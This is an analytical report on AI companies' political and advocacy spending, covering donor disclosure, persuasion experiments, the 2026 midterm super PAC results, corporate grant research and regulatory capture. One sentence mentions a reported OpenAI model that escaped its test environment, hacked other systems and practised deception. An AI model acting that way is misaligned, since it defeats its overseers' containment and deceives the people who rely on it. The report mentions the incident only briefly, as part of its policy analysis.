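Donors to unpopular causes can face danger if their names become public. In the 1950s, Alabama demanded the membership list of the NAACP, the civil-rights organization. The Supreme Court blocked the demand in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), because members whose names had been revealed earlier had lost jobs and received threats. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors. Anonymity can also lead readers to judge an argument on its merits. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote the *Federalist Papers* under the name "Publius".

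These reasons apply to AI politics too. An engineer might want to support stricter regulation without their employer finding out. A company that sells to the government might worry about its contracts if it funds opponents of the administration's policy. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has used subpoenas to learn who funds its critics. O'Leary, speaking for OpenAI, said the goal was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and whether their backers owned stakes in its competitors. The groups denied any connection to Elon Musk or Meta. OpenAI suspected Musk partly because the chair of one group lived in a house belonging to a company called Tesla Place, which an elderly couple owned and had named after their street.

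OpenAI's question was reasonable, and the child-safety groups could have asked the same one about the coalition. But OpenAI's subpoenas show how a large company can burden small critics when it tries to find out who funds them.

The case for donor privacy is strongest for individuals who give modest sums and could suffer for it. It is weaker for a company that gives millions to influence the laws it must follow, because the public has more reason to want the name and the company can better withstand criticism. A high reporting threshold would protect most individuals and still reveal the largest corporate gifts. A right to donor privacy does not include a right to mislead people about who is speaking. Build American AI could have kept its donors anonymous without anyone posing as "John Doomer".

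| Campaign | What the audience could not easily see | What disclosure would have changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-up list | The advertising behind it, and who funded the advertising | Legislators would know that a name cost about a dollar, though not how committed the person was |
| Influencer videos | Who commissioned the message | Viewers could treat a video as an advertisement |
| Anonymous accounts | That a vendor for an industry group ran them | The fake opponent would have had no purpose |
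| Children's safety coalition | OpenAI's funding and its role in founding the coalition | Groups could have asked about OpenAI's interests before endorsing; at least two might have declined |
| Delaware companies | Which firms did the work | Watchdogs could check for coordination and self-dealing; voters would learn little more about the donors |
| Public First Action's "Big Tech" message | Most of the group's donors | Viewers could judge whether other technology money was behind it |

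Disclosure also has to reach people when they need it. OpenAI's name was in California's records before the February emails went out, but that did not help the groups that received them, as a sentence in the email would have. On Build American AI's list and the influencer videos, a label naming the nonprofit would still not reveal its donors. The law would have to require 501(c)(4)s to disclose the large donors behind their advocacy, or the groups would have to do so voluntarily. Public First Action could start by naming the companies and large foundations among its donors, if it has any, and keep individuals' names private.

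## Does the spending change opinions, elections or laws?

Hidden donors are a bigger problem if the campaigns they pay for work. In theory, a campaign changes policy in several steps. An advertisement changes what people know, believe or care about. Some of those people call their legislators, or the legislators notice a change in the polls. A few legislators then change their positions, and their votes decide whether a bill passes. A campaign can fail at any step, so evidence that an advertisement persuades viewers doesn't prove that it changes a law.

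| Step | What a researcher would have to measure | Public evidence on AI policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising changes minds | Opinions of people randomly chosen to see it or not, at once and weeks later | Experiments with short texts, but not with the networks' own television advertisements |
| Legislators notice | Calls, letters and meetings in places with and without a campaign | An experiment with emails to legislators' offices |
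| Legislators change position | Votes of legislators randomly chosen as targets, compared with the rest | Only predictions and anecdotes |
| The law changes | Whether the changed votes decided the outcome | Only the campaigns' own claims |

Public First Action spent $300,000 asking New Jersey residents to tell Josh Gottheimer to oppose a preemption bill. To learn whether the ads worked, the group would have to compare his district with similar districts where it did not advertise, count the calls to his office and estimate how he would have voted anyway. It has not published any such findings.

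### Experiments on opinion

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest relevant experiment, a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some participants read a pessimistic, optimistic or balanced statement by an imaginary politician about the economic effects of AI and automation, while a control group read nothing. The researchers then asked everyone whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

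| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No significant change |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |

The pessimistic statement made more people want the government to act, but it did not make more of them willing to sign anything. This is a bad sign for Anthropic's stated aim of raising the salience of AI policy, which depends on people acting on opinions they already hold. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining difference between the groups. A real campaign repeats its message many times, so it might have more effect than a short text read once. The statements were about jobs, and a message about catastrophic risks might have a different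 effect.

People's beliefs about AI can also change much more than their views on regulating it. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed some of their 2,142 American participants a short text about AI's environmental effects. On a scale from −100 to 100, a negative text lowered beliefs about those effects by 29 points but raised support for regulating AI companies by only 5. A positive text raised beliefs by 21 points and lowered support for regulation by 4, a change that could be due to chance. The control group already leaned toward regulation, averaging 42.

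Brodeur and colleagues attributed some texts to a scientist and others to a journalist, and the choice made almost no difference. Public First Action's two former members of Congress may therefore help it less than they seem to. But the experiment did not include a messenger with a commercial interest, such as an AI company.

Television advertising is a harder test because viewers can ignore it. In *“Outside Lobbying” over the Airwaves*, Kalla and Broockman (2021) randomly assigned 31,404 voters to three weeks of interest-group advertisements about immigration or transgender rights. Three of the four advertisements hardly changed opinions, and the effect of the fourth faded within a day, although voters did remember a fact from one of them. Advertisements about AI policy may have more room to persuade, because the subject is newer and most people had probably made up their minds about immigration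 and transgender rights. Still, the result suggests that advertising can teach people a fact more easily than change their position.

A live event may have a larger effect, at least on people who choose to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of the audience at a talk and discussion at Harvard. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more. But the study had no comparison group, and an audience with a median estimate of 50% before the talk is not typical of the public.

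Campaign professionals run their own tests, mainly to choose between messages. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 where conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI risk. The firm recommended raising current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children before catastrophic risks. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) draws on tests of more than 1,000 political videos and concludes that populist messages about AI increased support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did.

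*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, dismisses the Blue Rose report as a Democratic messaging document. That fairly describes the report's purpose, but a party has good reason to want accurate tests of its own messages. A greater weakness is that the report gives no effect sizes, so readers can't tell how much support any video gained. Better evidence may come from the registered trial *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, which randomly assigned people to different videos in June 2026 and measured their support for AI regulation.

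### A public that already wanted regulation

It is hard to tell from polls taken before and after the campaigns whether they changed opinions, because most Americans already favored regulation when the campaigns began. Change Research surveyed 2,299 registered voters in March 2025, five months before Leading the Future was founded, and reported the results in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. A majority wanted stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. When the firm asked a similar question in April 2026, a majority again chose stricter rules, even at the risk of losing the lead in AI to China.

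Other polls also found majority support for regulation, although the size of the majority depends on the wording. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, and they preferred standards by 78% to 8%. The institute favors regulation, and "no regulation" is a more extreme position than Leading the Future's, so the gap probably exaggerates the public's disagreement with the network.

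A campaign for regulation therefore has few people left to persuade, and they are likely to be the most resistant. If it raised support from 65% to 67%, a pollster would need about 9,000 people in each of two surveys to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That is nine times the AI Policy Institute's sample. Even then, the pollster would not know whether the campaign or the news caused the change, or how much more support would have risen without Leading the Future's advertising.

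Campaigns have more room to change how much people care about AI. Blue Rose found early in 2026 that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters but had risen more than any other issue over the past year. Public First Action began its first large advertising campaigns that February, so they cannot explain most of the rise. News about data centers, jobs and chatbots is a more likely cause.

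### The 2026 elections

The election results are evidence about campaign spending, not education. Anthropic's $40 million could not be used for candidates' races, and many of the super PACs' advertisements did not mention AI.

The two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on Alex Bores's race in New York. Sledge counts $21.3 million in that race. Stan's figures are slightly higher, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him. Bores lost, although by both counts more of the AI money supported him than opposed him.

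Bores's defeat does not prove that the money spent supporting him was useless, since he might have done worse without it. Leading the Future also cannot be sure that its attacks beat him. A spokesperson for the network told ABC News (2026) that Bores was a "hypocrite" whose policies would weaken American leadership in AI, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. The network failed if it aimed to keep a supporter of regulation out of that seat, though the defeat may have helped if the aim was to warn other legislators against writing laws like New York's.

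The networks largely avoided close races in the general election. Sledge found that by October 29, only about 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The table shows some of the races in which AI groups spent money and excludes money from cryptocurrency groups. Most of the figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

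| Race | AI group's spending | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's affiliates: $4.1 million (White) or $4.8 million (Stan) for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, a Republican | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins, a Republican | Collins lost |
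| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques, a Republican, in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Evans lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost the general election |
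| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts, a Republican, in the primary | Ricketts won |

Democrats won all of these races except Nebraska's, regardless of which AI group spent money or what it wanted. The simplest explanation is that 2026 was a very good year for Democrats. Public First's side lost in Alabama, where it supported a Republican, and won in Colorado, where it opposed one, but neither result is much evidence of what voters thought of AI.

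White's headline totals are less useful here because they combine AI and cryptocurrency money. Crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election, and had spent $74.7 million on the losing side. But more than $64 million of that was crypto money in one Ohio Senate race. AI super PACs alone spent $79 million over the whole election cycle, including primaries.

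### Why win rates mislead

Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and ten who each have a 50% chance. It can expect 43 wins out of 50, a rate of 86%, even if its money changes nothing. A network can therefore raise its win rate by giving small amounts to likely winners, who may also be grateful.

Candidates backed by the crypto network Fairshake won about 92% of their races, according to its spokesman. White found that they won all 74 races in which they were the favorite, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones, about what a coin toss would produce. Leading the Future followed a similar strategy in the general election, spending about $10 million, mostly on safe seats.

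Public First says it spent more than $63 million in all, and ten of the 17 candidates it backed won. That total is more than twice what its super PACs spent on candidates, so it presumably includes the nonprofit's advocacy and running costs. Its win rate is lower than Fairshake's, but this doesn't show that Public First was less effective, since it may have chosen harder races. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together, a committee that favors AI and data-center regulation, won all six races in which it spent money, but that record may also depend on which races it chose.

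A fairer test would compare each candidate's result with forecasts made before the spending began. It would still be imperfect because super PACs can see private polls and may pick candidates who are already gaining support.

### Has any law changed?

There is no good public evidence that education or issue advertising funded by an AI company changed a particular vote in a legislature. In the best experiment on legislators and AI policy, Schiff and Schiff (2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Emails that included expert information got 28% more engagement than emails that only described the think tank, and emails that told a story got 34% more. Engagement meant clicking on a link or signing up for and attending a webinar. Outside groups can evidently get legislators' attention, which is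 useful to a company with a policy to explain, but the experiment did not measure support for any bill.

Researchers could test directly whether briefings influence legislators. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Adam Zelizer described giving legislators in a southern state information about randomly chosen bills and seeing whether their positions changed. A nonprofit could test its briefings on AI bills the same way.

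CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators respond to the concerns of local constituents and national politicians, and most strongly to those of politically engaged members of their own party. If so, Build American AI's list of half a million names may matter less than a few thousand people who regularly attend party meetings.

Both networks campaigned on preemption, so it is the obvious issue to examine. The Senate had rejected the moratorium almost unanimously before either network existed, so opposition was already strong. Public First Action might still take some credit for Congress not having overridden state AI laws by the midterms. Build American AI's advertising probably did not cause President Trump's executive order against state AI rules. The order came a month after the advertising began, but the White House was already seeking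 preemption.

Campaign money can also influence laws without changing the public's opinion of AI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes spending intended to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who propose them. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the spending "will certainly have an effect on how members of Congress vote". He may be right, but voting records don't capture bills that legislators drop out of fear before a vote. Researchers could look for fewer or weaker AI bills in states where the super PACs are active, but legislators in those states were often the most interested in regulation to begin with.

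White argues that legislators have less to fear from Fairshake after November, and the same applies to Leading the Future. Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Other explanations for the change in politics

Strong federal AI legislation looks much more likely than it did before the election. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, attributes this to the Democrats' sweep of Congress, and argues that AI did not decide votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. In a poll cited by Hiscott and Hendrycks, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more cited corruption, the cost of living or the Iran war. Congress could therefore pass an AI law in 2027 mainly because of voters' anger over other issues.

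To the extent that AI mattered, data centers probably mattered more than the subjects Anthropic wants to educate people about. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In South Carolina, the winning Democrat had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers helped Democrats win. People can oppose a data center near their homes for reasons unrelated to model evaluations or export controls. The ballot results are a bad sign for Build American AI's campaign for data centers, though that campaign focused on three states.

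AI incidents are another explanation. Engagious recommended telling voters about an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked others and practiced deception. An event like that can alarm legislators without any advertising, but a campaign may also spread the news or connect it to a bill, so the two effects are hard to separate. Public opinion can also affect the spending. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and the prospect of losing jobs, and Sledge's other observers also thought this was why the super PACs avoided close races.

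Supporters of regulation have nonetheless claimed the midterms as a victory. Stan reports that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Michael Kleinman, head of US policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said that "the pro-human movement is winning" (Kleinman 2026, *Statement*). They have good reason to say that politics has moved their way, but much less reason to credit their own spending.

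Leading the Future can point to its long list of supporters and to Bores's defeat, though he lost to another candidate who wanted AI safeguards. The network can also argue that Congress would have moved faster toward regulation without its money. Nobody can rule that out, but supporters of regulation could also argue that Congress would have moved faster toward preemption without their money.

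## What does research on other industries say about company-funded advocacy?

AI companies have paid for policy advocacy on a large scale for little more than a year, and much of that spending is not publicly recorded. Older industries have left more evidence. Their charitable foundations file tax returns that list each sizable grant, federal agencies publish the comments they receive on proposed rules, and lawsuits have forced tobacco companies to release internal documents. Researchers have used these records to study whether companies' gifts follow their political interests and whether the recipients then help the companies.

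### Grants that follow committee seats

*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) examines 324 foundations of large American companies from 1998 to 2014. Most of the foundations' grants went to ordinary charities, such as schools and social services. These grants can still please members of Congress, who may claim some credit when a charity in their district gets money.

The researchers measured how much each House member mattered to each company by taking the issues on which the company spent most in its lobbying reports and counting how many came under the member's committees. Then they compared each foundation's gifts to the same district over time, which removes the effect of lasting ties between a company and a district. For example, a bank with thousands of employees in New York would support charities there anyway, and New York's representatives often want seats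 on the Financial Services Committee.

Corporate foundations gave more to a district when its representative gained influence over issues that mattered to the company. Gifts fell when a representative left Congress, then recovered as the successor gained seniority. The companies' PAC contributions followed the same pattern. Charitable motives are hard to reconcile with this pattern, since a district's schools still need money after its representative leaves.

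PAC contributions responded much more strongly than charitable gifts. When the number of relevant issues rose by 1%, PAC contributions rose by 0.637% and charitable gifts by 0.040%. Bertrand and colleagues used these numbers to estimate how much corporate charity is political. They assumed that political gifts respond to committee seats exactly as PAC money does, and that other gifts don't respond at all. Then:

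political share × 0.637 = 0.040, so the political share is about 6.3%

This share of the $18 billion that American companies gave to charity in 2014 is $1.13 billion, about two and a half times their annual PAC contributions.

The estimate is rough, with a statistical margin of 2.7% to 10.4%, and the assumption about PAC money matters even more. If a committee seat raises the value of a PAC contribution twice as much as that of a gift, the political share doubles to 12.6%. The study also covers only foundations, which made less than a third of corporate gifts that year. Companies do not have to name the recipients of their direct gifts, so a company that wanted to hide a gift would probably make it directly.

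The study by Bertrand and colleagues is good evidence about why companies give, but it has no data on what they get in return, such as whether any legislator changed a vote.

Their other comparison shows how a simple correlation can mislead. Charities with a member of Congress on the board, or in a similar position, received grants from about five of the foundations on average, compared with fewer than 0.1 for other nonprofits. Accounting for size, location and field hardly reduced the gap. But when the researchers followed the same foundation and charity over time, each additional relevant issue raised the chance of a grant in a given year by only about 3.5%, from a base of 0.4%. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that much of the gap has nothing to do with committee seats. Politicians may simply join the boards of prominent charities that companies also like to fund.

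### Comments that follow grants

Nonprofits can also help a donor by agreeing with it in public. When a federal agency proposes a rule, anyone may comment, and the agency must consider the comments before finalizing it. A regulator may discount a bank's complaint about a banking rule but take it more seriously if a housing charity agrees.

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched foundation grants to comments that companies and nonprofits submitted between 2003 and 2016. The sample included 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits. A grant counted as recent if the company made it in the same calendar year as the comment or the year before.

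| What the researchers compared | Difference with a recent grant | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a nonprofit and its donor commented on the same rule | 76% more likely | Whether the grant changed the nonprofit's views or helped it express them |
| How similar their comments were | Closer by 6% of a standard deviation | Whether similar words meant similar positions |
| How similar the agency's discussion of the final rule was to the company's comment | Closer by 16% of a standard deviation | Whether the rule itself changed |
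| How often the agency named the company in that discussion | 33% more often | The same, and only some agencies regularly name commenters |

The result on commenting is the strongest. It comes from following the same company and nonprofit over time, so a lasting shared interest cannot explain it. In the strictest version of the test, commenting was not linked to grants made the following year. The 76% increase is from a low base, since a given company and nonprofit had less than a 0.2% chance of commenting on the same rule in any year.

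The evidence on wording is weaker, because the increase in similarity for the same company and nonprofit is small and only marginally significant. The researchers also measured how negative each comment was, to check whether nonprofits were using their donors' vocabulary to argue against them. They found no sign of this, nor any sign that a grant brought the tone of the two comments closer together.

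The results on final rules concern the agency's explanation, not the binding text. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules. About two thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text, and agencies often cited comments they went on to reject. A company whose grantees also comment seems to get more of the regulator's attention, but it may not get a more favorable rule.

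Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for the pattern. Some nonprofits may change what they tell regulators in return for money. Or a company may find nonprofits that already agree with it on a particular rule and give them the money to comment. The statistics cannot show which is more common. The researchers point out that the second explanation requires very precise targeting, because a company would have to fund each group just when the two happened to agree.

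Company funding can give a regulator a false impression even if no nonprofit changes its position. Suppose ten groups care about a rule, five on each side, and none can afford to write a comment. If a company pays the five that agree with it to write, the regulator receives five sincere comments in favor and none against, even though the groups are evenly split. A regulator who knew about the payments could take them into account.

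### What companies wrote in private

Internal documents and investigations can reveal motives that statistics can't. Bertrand and colleagues collected several cases, some of them close to a direct exchange of money for support. The Florida branch of the NAACP received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014, as the utility was asking the state to weaken its energy-efficiency goals, the branch filed supporting comments copied from the utility's lobbying materials. The state commission cited those comments when it cut the goals by 90%.

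British American Tobacco's documents show that it supported a Chinese health charity, the Beijing Liver Foundation, partly so that the charity would lobby the health ministry to focus on diseases such as hepatitis instead of smoking. The company wanted someone else to speak for it because it recognized that it could not "credibly, directly communicate with the Ministry" itself.

In the Mobil Foundation's budget proposal for 1994, staff included a paragraph headed "Benefits to Mobil" for most grants. They justified $35,000 for the National Safety Council partly by noting that Mobil, which had a seat on the council's board, had persuaded the board to oppose alternative fuel requirements until further studies were done. The grants with the clearest regulatory purpose made up about a tenth of the foundation's $1.2 million budget. That is not far from the 6.3% estimate, though one company's budget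 cannot confirm it.

These cases became public because they were embarrassing, so they can't show how common such cases are. Recipients don't always comply. The NAACP's St. Louis branch criticized coal in comments to the Environmental Protection Agency even though Peabody Coal was a frequent donor, and Peabody then stopped giving. Philip Morris's funding for the Young Women's Christian Association also ended after the organization signed a letter criticizing tobacco marketing. The prospect of losing funding can influence a group that wants another grant, even if the donor never edits what the group writes.

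### Three campaigns against youth smoking

Tobacco is also a rare case where researchers measured the results of company-funded public education. Philip Morris began a television campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", in 1998. The American Legacy Foundation ran a rival campaign, "truth", from 2000, with money from the tobacco companies' legal settlement with the states. In 2014 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started "The Real Cost", which it funds from fees on tobacco companies.

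| Campaign | Who controlled the message | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Think. Don't Smoke" | Philip Morris | Young people who remembered it were more likely to intend to smoke soon; no significant link with their beliefs about tobacco or with starting to smoke |
| "truth" | American Legacy Foundation | Young people who remembered it held stronger antismoking beliefs, were less likely to intend to smoke and started smoking less often |
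| The Real Cost | FDA | Young people with more exposure to it had lower odds of starting to smoke |

The results for the two older campaigns come from repeated surveys of the same young people, reported in *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009). For the FDA's campaign, Farrelly, Duke and colleagues followed 5,185 young people (*Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*, 2017).

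Neither study was a randomized experiment. Teenagers already curious about smoking may have remembered Philip Morris's advertisements better, so the campaign may not have caused their intentions. Some of the researchers also had a stake in the results. One worked for the foundation that ran "truth", and several of those who studied The Real Cost worked for the FDA.

Still, all three campaigns used tobacco companies' money, and only the one that a tobacco company controlled showed no sign of working. The "truth" campaign attacked the industry's own conduct, which Philip Morris is unlikely to have funded voluntarily. For AI, this suggests that control of the message matters more than the source of the money. It counts in favor of Anthropic's arrangement, in which Public First Action's leaders decide what to say, and against OpenAI's preference for keeping control. But the settlement and the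 fees were compulsory, so the tobacco companies could not stop paying when they disliked an advertisement, whereas Anthropic can decline to make a third gift.

### Companies that asked for regulation

Most research on company-funded advocacy in other industries is about companies resisting rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies promoted biased science and insisted there was too little evidence to act.

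DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, opposed restrictions for years. In 1986, however, it came out in favor of international limits, and governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol the next year. DuPont was developing substitutes that would sell better once the old chemicals were restricted, so its support for limits served its business, and the treaty also protected the public.

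Philip Morris's support for the 2009 law that gave the FDA power over tobacco is more ambiguous. Competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because its limits on advertising would make it harder for smaller brands to challenge the market leader. The law probably did protect Philip Morris's position, but it also created the fees that pay for The Real Cost, which may have kept some teenagers from smoking.

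### Evidence and industry ties in AI policy

To study the evidence that federal agencies receive about AI, Tran and colleagues counted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. At equal length, comments from universities and civil-society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses mostly cited websites. These findings do not support the common worry that AI companies will overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that nobody else can match.

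Many commenters of every kind cited their own research, and businesses did not stand out in this either. Across all commenters, 38 organizations accounted for 55% of self-citations. Of businesses' self-citations, 64% were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities, but the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

These counts are a poor measure of what companies know. A developer can describe how its own model behaves without citing anything, and regulators may have no other source for that information. The counts also exclude reports attached to comments, where a company might put its technical evidence. The "business" category covers any company that commented, not only AI developers.

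Comparing this study with *Hall of Mirrors* reveals a larger limitation. Tran and colleagues sorted commenters by type of organization, not by funder, so a nonprofit that depends on an AI company's money counts as civil society. The study therefore cannot show how much of the evidence from civil society is independent of the industry.

Casper and colleagues found undisclosed ties of this sort in research on AI policy. Seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that far-reaching rules should have to meet a high standard of evidence. The article did not disclose that five of them had ties to companies. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others had co-founded technology companies that AI rules might affect. The researchers later added a note that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the companies.

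This is a clear failure to disclose, but weak evidence that the companies influenced the article. The other twelve signed it too, and many people without a financial interest also want better evidence before governments act. Casper and colleagues themselves want governments to regulate sooner, starting with rules that would produce more evidence. Their stronger argument is that readers might have judged the article differently if they had known about the ties.

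### What carries over to AI developers

A nonprofit's agreement with its donor is weaker evidence than it looks, even if the nonprofit is sincere, and this finding should apply to AI better than the others. OpenAI's child-safety coalition is a close match, because the groups that endorsed its priorities would have looked independent to a legislator. Bertrand and colleagues also found stronger effects on contentious rules and in industries dominated by a few companies, and both conditions hold for advanced AI.

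The effects were weaker under Republican administrations, perhaps because their appointees care less about what nonprofits think. Much of the dispute over AI is about bills in Congress and state legislatures, which have no equivalent of the public comment file, so nobody knows whether grants work the same way there.

The 6.3% estimate measures the hidden political share of gifts to ordinary charities. It should not be applied to Anthropic's $40 million, because Anthropic announced those gifts and Public First Action exists to influence policy. The estimate is more relevant to programs such as the teachers' academy that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic fund. Researchers could check whether AI companies' education grants go to the districts of legislators who oversee them, but only if the companies disclose the recipients.

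*Hall of Mirrors* applies only partly to Public First Action. If the group had already raised $30 million from other donors, as Brad Carson says, Anthropic probably funded a group that already shared its views. Officials who know about Anthropic's gifts can take them into account, but they can't do so for gifts from the group's anonymous donors.

The history of denial and delay fits opponents of AI regulation better than it fits Anthropic. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, arguing that governments should not adopt new rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Tobacco's defenders argued similarly in the 1960s, but that doesn't make Casado wrong, because the evidence against cigarettes was already strong by then and the evidence on AI's largest risks is more disputed.

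DuPont is a closer parallel for a developer that asks for stricter rules. The company stood to profit and was also right about the danger. Outsiders could tell because scientists outside DuPont had measured the damage to the ozone layer. With AI, the companies that make the most capable models still hold much of the evidence about them.

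## How can an observer tell whether the spending serves safety or the company?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

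Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) explains the argument that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only it can easily meet, which would eliminate startups and open-source models as competitors.

Critics of Leading the Future and Meta make nearly the opposite accusation, that companies spend money to keep rules weak and profits high. Campaign Legal Center makes no exception for Anthropic, describing AI developers, executives and investors as one small group using money to drown out everyone else. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

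### What capture means

The economist George Stigler set out the classic version of the theory of regulatory capture in 1971. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains that his argument was about incentives and did not assume that regulators were corrupt. If a rule is worth $300 million to three companies and costs 100 million households $5 each, the public loses $200 million more than the companies gain. But each company has $100 million at stake and will hire lobbyists to protect it, while few households will write to Congress over $5.

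AI is a likely place for regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, lists three conditions that make capture easier: fast innovation, companies that know much more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. Officials who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, and many of those people work for the companies.

Capture can make rules too strict as well as too weak. A large company may support a costly rule because it hurts competitors more, a tactic economists call raising rivals' costs. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, combines this idea with the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", which the economist Bruce Yandle proposed in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors for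 the day. In R Street's account, sincere campaigners draw legislators' attention to a technology's possible harms, and industry lobbyists then shape the resulting rules to suit themselves.

In AI, safety advocates would be the Baptists and Anthropic would be the bootlegger. But the theory fits supporters of light rules equally well. People who sincerely worry about small startups or competition with China make the public argument, and venture capitalists with AI investments provide much of the money.

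### What experts feared

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, conducted in early 2024, with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society. None of them worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Most worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Experts discussed companies using AI policy against competitors in only three interviews.

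One expert said that AI companies were not trying to build such regulatory barriers because they had not yet turned their models into successful products. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic alone earned $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Another said these barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. This is still a good argument about the most capable models, because a reporting rule is not what keeps out a startup that cannot afford the computing power.

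The experts named agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, and donations and gifts in only four. These counts predate the AI super PACs, so they are weak evidence of how important money is now. A sample of 17 also can't show how common any practice is.

In the study, Wei and colleagues count a policy as captured only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. Lobbying for a good policy is therefore not capture, and neither is lobbying that fails. By this definition, Sacks could accuse Anthropic of attempting capture, but he would have to identify a harmful rule to show that it had succeeded. Most of the experts thought US AI policy had not been captured. The researchers also warn that companies sometimes allege capture to serve their own interests, and cite Andreessen Horowitz as one example.

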